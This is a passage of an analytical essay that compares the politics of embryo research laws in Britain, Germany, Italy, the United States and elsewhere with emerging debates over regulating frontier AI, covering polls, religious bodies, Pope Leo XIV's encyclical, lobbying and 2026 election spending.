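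This affects where a law can draw the line. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reports that the Warnock committee chose the primitive streak as the basis for its limit at a meeting on 9 November 1983. People can argue that the limit is too early or too late, but an embryo reaches that stage at about the same age now as it did then. A training compute threshold has no fixed link to danger, which depends on what a model can do and who can use it. As developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of compute, a fixed threshold will miss systems that legislators would have wanted to cover. Legislators would have to keep revising it, relying on forecasts that companies and their critics dispute.

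Forecasts also mattered less in the embryo debate than they do in the AI debate. Supporters of embryo research needed people to believe in future cures, but an opponent who considered an embryo a person didn't need to predict anything. With AI, supporters promise medical and economic progress and opponents warn of disasters, so both sides depend on predictions and new evidence should be able to change more minds. No experiment could show whether an embryo has a right to life, but a serious AI accident could strengthen the case for restrictions, and a long safety record could weaken it.

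There are exceptions on both sides. Some opponents of embryo research feared consequences, such as a return to eugenics, and some objections to AI concern dignity rather than a predicted disaster. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, bans certain systems that score people on their social behaviour, partly because such scoring may violate human dignity.

The closest parallel to an embryo ban would be a law that protects AI systems themselves. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed that governments ban until 2050 any research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so, because a conscious system might suffer. The moral argument for such a ban would have the same structure as the one behind Germany's embryo law, but the ban would lack a biological landmark, since scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine.

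### What Americans think about AI

In a survey of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). Majorities of both parties chose "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans doing so (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

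This majority has been less sensitive to wording than the majorities on embryos were. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said "too quickly" even though people could also answer "not sure", as 16% did. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey that Roser cites, 52% were "more concerned than excited", 9% were "more excited than concerned", and 37% chose the middle answer.

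The comparison with embryo polls isn't quite fair. These questions are about pace or general feelings, and they aren't written to persuade anyone, as those from the diabetes charity and the bishops were. A closer match would be a poll with one version describing the cures AI might find and another describing the people it might kill. Americans seem to want several things at once. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half say the same of promoting innovation.

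YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If this gap widens, AI could come to represent a broader conflict between the parties, as Green thinks the embryo did. For now, majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast.

Americans are also unusual. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to worry more about the future (Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Opinion about AI therefore seems to vary between countries in ways that could help explain different laws, though governments do not always follow public opinion,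 as Austria's did not.

### Would people refuse a trade-off, or change their vote?

Psychologists call a value "protected" when a person refuses to trade it for any benefit. Many opponents of embryo research hold such a value, so a promising new therapy would not change their minds. To find out whether people object to AI in the same way, a pollster would have to ask if they would still object once it was safe and very useful. Asking whether AI is developing too fast cannot show this, because someone who says yes may only want more testing.

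The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause in its development until safety is proven. A person can support such a pause and still welcome the technology once it is proven safe. Nearly three-quarters also supported a different policy of slow, heavily regulated development. The answers are good evidence of unease, but they don't show that most people consider building advanced AI wrong in itself.

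Concern about AI also affects elections only if people vote on it. AI has entered American campaigns partly through data centres, which Ortutay and Sanders describe as prominent in major races before the 2026 midterms. Most Americans oppose building more of them, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). But voters may oppose a data centre because of noise or higher electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence.

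Neither party has become the natural choice for people who want AI to slow down. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Opponents of embryo research, by contrast, already had a party that would act on their views by the time Bush restricted stem cell funding.

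## Does religious politics predict where bans appear?

A more religious country does not necessarily have stricter laws on embryo research. Americans go to church more than Germans do, and their politicians talk more about God, yet an American scientist can legally do embryo research that would be a crime in Germany.

Banchoff uses this puzzle to question the common contrast between a religious America and a secular Europe. Germany's main churches have fewer active worshippers than American churches, but they have an official standing that American churches lack. The state recognises them and collects taxes on their behalf, and the press reports their positions widely.

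"Religion" can mean how devout the public is, what a tradition teaches about the early embryo, or whether churches have allies in parties and governing coalitions. A country can have one of these factors without the others, and they don't have the same effect on law.

### Devout people and strict laws

The best evidence on individual believers comes from surveys in 2005, when the stem cell debate was at its height. *Religion and the public ethics of stem-cell research* (Allum, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2017) compares about 25,000 people in the European Union, 2,000 in Canada and 1,200 in the United States. Not everyone answered every question, so its statistical models use 10,761 people. The table shows the percentage who approved of stem cell research under either the usual regulation or tighter control.

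| Attendance at religious services | United States | Canada | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a week | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Once a week | 63% | 70% | 46% |
| About once a month | 77% | 81% | 56% |
| Twice a year or less | 87% | 86% | 64% |

Approval of stem cell research differed by 39 percentage points between the most and least frequent attenders of religious services in the United States, but by only 15 in Europe. Even so, about half of the most frequent attenders in each of the three regions approved.

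The regression measured approval on four levels, from "under no circumstances" to "under the usual regulation". With each step up in religious attendance, approval was lower by 0.11 of a level in Europe and about 0.2 in the United States. But attendance predicted individual views poorly. The region where people lived explained 2.8% of the variation in approval, and adding attendance raised this to only 5.3%.

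Beliefs about the research itself explained far more of the variation in approval. When Allum and colleagues added people's views of its morality and benefits, the model explained 35.6%. A one-point difference in moral acceptability went with a 0.30 difference in approval among Americans but only 0.13 among Europeans. A one-point difference in perceived benefit went with a 0.28 difference among Americans and 0.59 among Europeans. Europeans seem to have judged the research mainly by its usefulness, while Americans seem to have given morality and usefulness about equal weight.

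Interviewers told Americans and Canadians about progress on diabetes, multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease, but gave Europeans a shorter description of the research that named no diseases. Allum and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, but wording shifted American majorities considerably in other polls. The differences within each region are more reliable evidence because people there heard much the same description.

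Overall approval was 73% in the United States and 62% in Europe, where many more people had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, European approval was also about 73%. Laws differed greatly despite this similar approval, so the devotion of individual believers cannot explain much of the legal difference. Hughes found that religious countries were less permissive, which may be due as much to religious teaching and political parties as to personal faith.

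Not all devout politicians voted for restrictions either. Senator Bill Frist, a Republican who believed that human life begins at conception, disagreed with President Bush in 2005 and supported federal funding. Another Republican senator, Orrin Hatch, had already decided after much prayer that "being pro-life means helping the living".

### Churches with allies in parliament

In 1984 the Evangelical Church in Germany, the country's main Protestant body, said in a report that an embryo at its first cell division had the same ethical quality as a foetus early in pregnancy. Protestants elsewhere often disagreed, as the Archbishop of York did in Britain. The report put Germany's Protestant leadership close to the Catholic position, and the two churches issued their first joint policy declaration when parliament took up the embryo bill. They wrote that "even the smallest step" towards destroying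 embryos for research "crosses an important line", however great the goals of the research.

The declaration probably did not decide the law, because the justice ministry had published its first draft three years earlier, and the Greens and many Social Democrats opposed the research for their own reasons. But the declaration left Christian Democrats who favoured research without support from either church, and it gave the secular left respectable allies.

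Italy's strict law also came from a cross-party alliance, but a mainly Catholic one. The Christian Democratic party, which had dominated Italian governments since the 1940s, collapsed in the early 1990s after a series of corruption cases. Catholic politicians then spread across the new parties, and both the centre-right and the centre-left competed for Catholic voters. When Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right government put Law 40 to parliament, Catholic members of the opposition voted for it too. Measuring religious influence by the size of Christian Democratic parties would have wrongly predicted a looser law, because Italy's party had disappeared a decade before Law 40 passed.

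Opponents of the law collected enough signatures to force a referendum in June 2005 on repealing parts of it, including the limits on embryo research. Such a referendum is valid in Italy only if more than half of the electorate votes, so Cardinal Camillo Ruini, who led the bishops' conference, urged Catholics to stay at home. About 26% of the electorate voted, and the law survived, although about 88% of those who voted on the research question wanted to loosen the limits.

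The bishops' tactic in 2005 was clever because Ruini's side could count everyone who didn't care, but for the same reason the turnout doesn't measure the bishops' influence. Every Italian referendum of this type between 1997 and 2009 failed to reach the quorum, including several in which the Church had no interest. When the Church needed a majority, to repeal the divorce law in 1974 and to restrict abortion in 1981, its side lost clearly.

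Judges later removed many of the fertility rules that the referendum had failed to change. The Constitutional Court struck down the limit of three embryos per treatment in 2009, the ban on donated eggs and sperm in 2014, and in 2015 the rule that kept fertile couples with serious genetic diseases from having embryos tested. But the ban on embryo research survived. Adelina Parrillo, whose partner had died in a bombing in Iraq in 2003, wanted to donate their five frozen embryos to science. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against her in 2015 by 16 votes to one, and the Constitutional Court left the matter to parliament the following year. Patients could argue that the fertility rules harmed their health, but scientists had no equally strong claim against the research ban.

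Catholic tradition alone does not predict which European governments sided with Italy. In November 2005, Italy, Austria, Germany, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland and Slovakia asked the European Union to exclude stem cell research from its next research budget. All of them except Germany were mostly Catholic, but so were Spain and Belgium, which did not sign the request.

In the Netherlands, by contrast, religious parties have kept their influence while the country has become one of Europe's most secular. From 1994 to 2002 it had its first governments without a religious party since 1918. Those governments drafted the Embryo Act of 2002, which lets scientists use surplus embryos up to day 14. The act also forbids making embryos for research, but legislators meant that ban to be temporary.

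Christian parties returned to government in 2002, and the temporary ban stayed in place. In 2016 the health minister, a Liberal, proposed lifting it for some research. After the 2017 election, her party and the progressive D66 could form a majority only with the Christian Democrats and the small, orthodox Protestant ChristenUnie, whose five seats brought the coalition to 76 of 150. The coalition kept the ban, at about the time surveys first found that most Dutch adults had no religion.

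The Dutch Christian parties had enough leverage to delay a change that most members of parliament might have accepted, but they did not get a new prohibition, and research on surplus embryos continued. The delay also fits Engeli's point that governments avoid reopening moral conflicts, since the other coalition partners had budgets and taxes to settle and could drop the embryo issue without losing much.

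### Permission from religious authorities

Religious parties have even more leverage in Israel, where they have sat in most governing coalitions, yet they did not use it to stop embryonic stem cell research. Religious leverage leads to restriction only if the religion objects to the research. Jewish law explains the Israeli case fairly well. The Talmud describes an embryo in its first 40 days as "mere water", many rabbis hold that an embryo outside the womb does not have the status of a foetus, and the duty to save life overrides most other commandments. In 2001 two leading American Orthodox organisations wrote to President Bush in support of research on surplus embryos.

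In 2002 Iran's Supreme Leader and highest religious authority, Ayatollah Khamenei, issued a fatwa, or religious opinion, that experiments on human embryos were consistent with Shia tradition. Shia teaching holds that a human being receives a soul 120 days after conception, so a five-day-old embryo does not yet have one. Scientists may use surplus embryos but may not make embryos for research, and Khamenei warned them not to let the work lead to cloning a person.

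For *Human embryonic stem cell science and policy* (2013), Saniei interviewed 30 scientists, embryologists and ethics committee members at five Iranian research centres in 2010 about this policy. Several credited the flexibility of Shia law, which gives jurists wide scope to reason about new problems. Saniei adds two other explanations. Iran had already accepted egg, sperm and embryo donation, so stem cell research was a smaller step, much as it was in Britain after 1990. There was also little public debate in which opponents could have organised.

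The people Saniei interviewed had a stake in the research, and their comparison with Sunni countries is too simple. Turkey, which is mostly Sunni, has a policy similar to Iran's, and many Sunni scholars accept research on surplus embryos. Tunisia, also mostly Sunni, bans it. In his fatwa, Khamenei congratulated scientists who had already produced stem cell lines. Iran's leaders wanted the country to lead the region in science, and that ambition seems to have made them want to permit research that religious teaching allowed.

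### What Pope Leo asks of governments

Pope Leo XIV set out a detailed Catholic position on AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) released on 25 May 2026. He mainly asks states to regulate AI. In paragraph 106 he calls for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who do not give up their responsibility. In paragraph 107 he asks for open discussion of the ethical rules built into AI systems, judged by shared standards of social justice. He objects to a small group of people deciding those rules, even if they aim to make AI more moral.

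Reuters' *Pope Leo urges world to 'slow down' on AI* (2026) reports that Pope Leo also urged governments to slow AI development and argued that the ownership of data should not be left only to private companies. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* describes his repeated appeals to developers and politicians to slow down and reflect. A legislator could read those appeals as a call for a legal limit on training or merely as advice to take more care.

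Leo's later remarks favour the milder reading. In August he told Catholic legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He asked for laws that protect privacy, prevent exploitation and make the use of new technology transparent (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*). In September he told reporters that he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*).

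Pope Leo is much more specific about weapons. In October, ahead of a November meeting in Geneva, he encouraged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision (Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had asked for a binding treaty.

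A Catholic legislator can work out how to vote on almost any embryo research bill from the Church's teaching on embryos, but its teaching on AI doesn't offer the same guidance on AI bills. A legislator who accepts all of the teaching on AI could vote for licences, safety tests, disclosure rules or a training compute threshold, and could also vote against a ban on superintelligence.

The Church also cannot transfer its argument about embryos to AI. At a Vatican meeting on 30 October, Pope Leo insisted that machines are tools, not persons, and should have no legal status (Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026)). He is therefore unlikely to support Metzinger's proposed ban on research into artificial consciousness.

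### Evangelicals, Jews and Muslims

American evangelicals are divided between supporting the AI industry's growth and wanting to control it. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in 2023 asking government and industry to develop and regulate AI with great care. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders close to President Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him that the country should win the AI race without building smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control.

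Jewish and Muslim leaders have mostly acted with Catholics on AI. The Vatican launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM as early signatories. Representatives of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation, joined in 2023. The Rome Call lists principles such as transparency, impartiality and privacy, but it is not binding, and a company can sign it without changing how it trains a model.

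Embryo laws could differ between Italy, Israel and Iran partly because Catholic, Jewish and Shia authorities taught different things about the first days of life. These traditions have no comparable disagreement about AI, so a country's main religion is a poor predictor of the AI law it will adopt.

There is also little evidence that religious bodies have changed a vote or a bill on frontier AI. The most plausible example is the US Senate's decision in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Some conservative Christian groups had campaigned against the ban, but so had state officials from both parties, child safety campaigners and musicians. The vote was 99 to 1, so nobody can show that any one group was decisive.

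### The German pattern or the American one?

In Germany, religious and secular critics of embryo research wanted the same ban and got it. In the United States, organised religious opponents mostly faced a secular coalition of scientists and patients, and neither side got the national law it wanted.

So far the critics of AI look more like the German alliance. The Vatican's bioethics academy organised its October meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a secular group. In 2025 that institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. The signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the evangelical Moore and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Campaigners for a pause also drew on the encyclical, as in PauseAI's *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*.

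Lawyers can support much of what Pope Leo wants without sharing his faith. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, points out in *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that the encyclical closely echoes established international law.

Even the industry has not treated the pope as an opponent. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical and asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, published by the US Conference of Catholic Bishops. German scientists were rarely so friendly with the bishops who wanted to ban their work. Olah's welcome may be sincere, but it suggests that the encyclical threatens AI companies much less than the Embryo Protection Act threatened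 embryologists.

AI's critics also lack the German alliance's agreement on a specific law. A Catholic bishop and a Green feminist disagreed about abortion but could support the same clause in the criminal code. PauseAI wants a halt to the most dangerous development, Leo wants oversight and accountability, and Moore and Rodriguez want the United States to stay ahead. They agree most readily that AI should not make decisions about life and death.

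If these groups influence legislation, the early results will probably be bans on particular uses, such as autonomous weapons, and laws that deny AI legal personhood, like those already passed in Utah and Idaho. This alliance is less likely to bring about limits on how capable a model may be, unless its religious members move closer to PauseAI's position.

The American pattern could still develop. Leo angered Trump in 2026 by criticising the Iran war, and if Republicans come to regard the pope as a political opponent, his support for regulation could make them less likely to favour it. Evangelicals would matter more than Catholics, because many are loyal to Trump and some of their leaders share Leo's worries. A split between evangelical leaders and the White House over AI would be early evidence for the German pattern. If evangelical leaders instead defended AI companies against a liberal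 pope, AI would be becoming another party issue.

Outside the United States, coalition agreements probably predict AI restrictions better than church attendance does. Even in a secular country, a small religious party could make AI restrictions a condition of joining a government. But ChristenUnie succeeded by defending a ban that an earlier parliament had passed, while a party that wanted to limit frontier AI would usually have to get a new restriction passed.

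## Did lobbying by scientists and companies decide the outcome?

Scientists lobbied for embryo research in Britain, Germany and the United States, but with different allies and at different times. In February 1985, when the House of Commons voted for Enoch Powell's bill to ban the research, British scientists had no campaign of their own. The bill ran out of time that June, partly because the Labour MP Dennis Skinner used up its last debate with a procedural motion about a by-election. The campaign that many supporters credit with saving British embryo research began that November.

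### British scientists and their patients

Scientists, doctors, patients and MPs founded the campaign, called Progress, in November 1985. It introduced MPs to couples who were infertile or carried an inherited disease, and encouraged patients to write to their own MPs. Unlike embryologists, couples who had lost a child could not be accused of defending their careers. Some MPs also spoke from experience of losing a child. Dafydd Wigley, a Welsh nationalist who supported the research, had lost two sons to an inherited disease.

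Progress also benefited from the timing of a new result. On 19 April 1990, four days before the Commons voted, Alan Handyside, Robert Winston and colleagues at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported the first pregnancies from tested embryos. They had removed a single cell from each embryo about three days after fertilisation and checked it for a Y chromosome. The couples risked passing on diseases that mainly affect boys, so the doctors transferred only female embryos. Two women were expecting healthy twin girls. Supporters had been promising such a test for years and could now tell MPs that it worked.

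Between the Commons votes of 1985 and 1990, the number of supporters rose by 298, while the number of opponents fell by only 45. Most of the new supporters had therefore probably either not voted in 1985 or entered Parliament since. Mulkay found that campaigners did win over many firm opponents, but the campaign group Progress may have achieved as much by getting sympathetic MPs to turn up as by changing minds.

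### Why German scientists had less influence

German scientists ran no comparable campaign when parliament debated imported stem cells. Banchoff describes the German Research Foundation, the country's main funding agency, as passive in 2001, and says only one leading scientific figure, Hubert Markl of the Max Planck Society, came out strongly for the research. "Passive" is a little harsh, because the foundation had recommended work on imported cells in May 2001. But it then waited for parliament to decide, and no large patient movement supported it.

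The foundation asked for more once scientists had worked under the import compromise for a few years. In November 2006 it complained that German science could make only "a limited contribution" and called for an end to all limits on importing lines derived from surplus embryos. It still did not ask parliament to let Germans derive lines themselves, and it continued to oppose research cloning.

Banchoff thinks this pressure helped bring about the 2008 change. However, the scientists got about as much as their new allies in the church and the governing party would support. The foundation had asked parliament to abolish the cutoff date, but parliament moved it once, which Wolfgang Huber, the leading Protestant bishop, had said in January 2008 he could accept. Chancellor Angela Merkel had called for looser rules after meeting Huber in November 2006, and in December 2007 a Christian Democratic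 party conference narrowly refused to rule out a new date.

### Patients and money in California

American patients and scientists formed a much stronger alliance, and after 2001 they lobbied Congress to lift President Bush's funding restriction. Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, publicly joined them in 2004. They eventually won majorities in both chambers but could not overcome Bush's veto.

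In California the same kind of alliance could bypass politicians, because citizens can put a law directly to the voters. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had type 1 diabetes, led the campaign for Proposition 71 in 2004. Supporters spent more than $20 million and opponents less than $1 million. The actor Christopher Reeve, who had been paralysed in a riding accident, recorded an advertisement for the campaign shortly before he died that October. In November 59% of voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research.

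Money alone doesn't explain why California's stem cell measure passed. In Missouri in 2006, supporters of a measure to protect stem cell research spent about $30 million, most of it from one couple, and won only 51% of the vote. New Jersey's voters rejected $450 million in stem cell bonds in 2007, although the governor had campaigned for them. California also had a liberal electorate, a large biotechnology industry, and a governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, who broke with his party to support the measure.

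The campaigners also wrote the law, which gave universities, patient groups and companies seats on the 29-member board of California's stem cell institute. Some of these organizations could expect to receive grants from the institute, and critics complained for years about conflicts of interest.

### Guidelines in place of a law

Bush's policy left privately funded research without national rules, so scientists wrote their own through the National Academies, private bodies that advise the American government on science. In April 2005 the Academies published voluntary guidelines for work with embryonic stem cells. They recommended that each institution set up an oversight committee that included members of the public, and that researchers stop growing embryos at 14 days and pay egg donors only their expenses. Most major research universities followed the guidelines, and California made much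 of the text binding on scientists it funded.

The guidelines probably did not hold off a federal law, because Congress was deadlocked over cloning and was not close to passing a licensing law. They probably helped most by reassuring universities that were nervous about the research. British scientists had earlier set up their own voluntary licensing body, which postponed a law and influenced its content but did not prevent it.

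### Did lobbying change the result?

The British campaign was united, began more than four years before the decisive vote and had patients as allies. It also had a sympathetic government, so its success can't show what lobbying achieves alone. The American comparison is more useful, because a similar alliance lost to a president's veto in Washington and won a popular vote in California. The main difference was the procedure, although Californians were also more supportive of the research than the country as a whole.

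McManigal makes a broader case for institutions by comparing stem cells with genetically modified crops. The United States was permissive about the crops and restrictive about stem cells, while Britain did the opposite. If one country simply had more powerful scientists and companies, it should have been permissive about both.

McManigal's explanation is that each country was permissive where it already had a working system of oversight. In 1986 the American government divided responsibility for genetically modified products among its existing agencies, which were already approving crops by the time protesters demanded boycotts and compulsory labels in the 1990s. European oversight was still unfinished when the crops arrived, and consumers had just been through the scandal over "mad cow" disease. McManigal also argues that the oversight systems changed which groups lobbied and what those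 groups wanted.

One weakness of this comparison is that the opponents also differed. Americans who opposed embryo research had the support of a major party, while those who opposed modified crops did not. That difference could explain much of the American part of the pattern without reference to earlier institutions. Even so, the embryo cases fit the view that lobbying works best where a government or a procedure already gives lobbyists an opportunity. Lobbying probably raised the margin in Britain and brought the money to California sooner, but it could not legalize research on German embryos or override an American president.

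### What AI companies spend in Washington

AI companies have far more money than the embryologists had. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That figure includes some payment for other work, because a firm that lobbies on both AI and taxes may report a single fee, and it omits what companies spend on their own lobbyists.

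Spending has continued to rise. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025 (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, though it also lobbies on social media and other issues (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

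The companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Other industries lobby against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and wants to protect its members' copyrights. Bloomberg Government found that an association of songwriters and music publishers paid more to outside lobbyists than Anthropic did.

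AI companies also lack allies like the patients, including people with Parkinson's disease, who asked MPs to permit embryonic stem cell research. Few voters have asked Congress to protect AI developers. The people who deal with the industry most directly often live near a planned data centre, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area.

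### The elections of 2026

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also large donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's support. The two networks spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

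Anthropic supported Public First's side indirectly, announcing a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit in February 2026 (WYSU, 2026). Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without gaining an obvious ally.

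Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The biggest exception was the $4.8 million that committees linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Before election day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

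White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. But cryptocurrency committees had spent about $170 million of the $250 million, so the result is better evidence about their influence than about that of AI committees.

The elections are also a poor test of influence. Democrats won control of Congress, and opposition to data centres affected important races (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Some Republicans who lost with AI money behind them would have lost without it too. Backing winners in safe seats doesn't show that the money persuaded voters, but it may buy goodwill from people who will vote on AI bills. And a state legislator who saw $8 million go into defeating Bores might hesitate to write a similar law. Campaign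 Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on election spending, argues that companies tend to get the policies they have paid for. The midterms did not show that, but votes in the new Congress could test it.

By late June, committees that favoured AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, against $22 million from those that favoured light regulation (Fortune, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, repeated a common but mistaken claim when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". British embryologists never faced a rival campaign financed from within their own field.

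### Calls for limits from inside the industry

Embryo researchers nearly always defended their field against restriction. A famous exception was Jacques Testart, a biologist who had helped produce France's first IVF baby. In 1986 he announced that he would stop working on techniques that could lead to the genetic selection of embryos, and he asked others to consider limits too, but few of his colleagues followed him.

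Like Testart, many people in AI have warned about their own field, and some of them run its companies. On 23 September 2026 Amodei and Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for international safeguards. Amodei said that a badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI (Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei wanted states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Both men also praised the technology's benefits, and neither appears to have asked for a general halt.

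The British and American governments responded to the same testimony in opposite ways. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the executives that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. The executives strengthened Miliband's case but did not persuade a US administration that had already decided against such rules, much as American patients could not persuade Bush.

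Some AI company employees are more alarmed than their executives. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of them think the problem can be solved, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. The sources are not a random sample, so the report can't show what share of employees agree. No similar report came out of the embryo laboratories, where staff did not think their experiments might endanger the public.

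This division among AI developers could matter a great deal to legislators. A British MP who wanted to ban embryo research in 1990 had to go against almost every scientist who worked on it. But legislators on both sides of the debate over restricting frontier AI can quote people who build it.

### Do the companies want rules that suit them?

The executives may have appealed for regulation out of self-interest. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. Safety tests cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost OpenAI, and strict rules on releasing models could hurt developers who let anyone download theirs. Export controls, which Anthropic lobbies on, hold back Chinese rivals. White, who tracks the industry's election spending, told WYSU that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate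 competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

OpenAI's conduct gives this explanation some support. Altman asked the Security Council for safeguards in the same year that his company's president helped finance the main campaign for light regulation. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants a single set of rules that it can help write, instead of 50 sets from the states, but harder to reconcile if it wants strict limits soon. Scientists have also made concessions that required little sacrifice. American scientific societies supported a ban on reproductive cloning, which hardly any of their members wanted to attempt, while they defended research cloning.

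Self-interest explains Anthropic's position less completely. The company has backed a network that defends state AI laws, which apply to Anthropic too. Self-interest explains the employees' position least of all, because many of them own shares that would lose value if their company stopped releasing its best models.

A company can profit from a warning it sincerely believes, so its motives may never be clear. It is easier to examine which restrictions each company will accept. If a company supported a limit on training that stopped its own next model before its competitors', self-interest would be a poor explanation. None of the requests Amodei made in New York would have stopped his company's model first, because common standards apply to every company at once.

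## Did economic competition loosen the rules?

Lobbyists for a new technology often warn that strict rules will drive it abroad. In 2005 the Princeton biologist Lee Silver predicted that venture capitalists would put their stem cell money into countries such as Singapore, "where the political environment is more friendly" (*U.S. lags in stem cell work, study finds*, The Daily Princetonian, 2005). A few years later, *Germany must change its stem cell law*, an article in the pharmaceutical trade publication Scrip, argued that the ban on domestically produced cell lines was keeping Germany from competing with other high-technology countries.

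If governments had believed these warnings, strict countries should have loosened their laws after 1998, and the differences between countries should have shrunk. A country with strict rules would have lost scientists and companies to permissive rivals, and its government would have relaxed the rules to win them back.

Many countries loosened their laws. Britain, Germany, France and Switzerland all allowed more research in the decade after 2000 than before. Australia banned research cloning in 2002 but permitted it in December 2006, after an independent review. The United States dropped President Bush's cutoff date in 2009.

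But the differences lasted, and some countries moved the other way. In 2004 Italy passed one of the strictest laws in Europe, and Canada made research cloning a crime. Germany has not moved its cutoff date since 2008. Competition was also only one of several reasons countries loosened their rules. In 2000 British ministers talked mostly about cures, and in 2006 German scientists complained about old and contaminated cell lines.

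From 2007, governments could also compete by funding iPS cells, without changing their embryo laws. Japan, where scientists had struggled with slow approvals for embryo research, is the clearest example. Among the 20 countries that publish the most biomedical research, it had the strongest relative focus on iPS cells (Xu, Boggio and Ballabeni, 2015, *Countries’ Biomedical Publications and Attraction Scores*).

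### Singapore and South Korea

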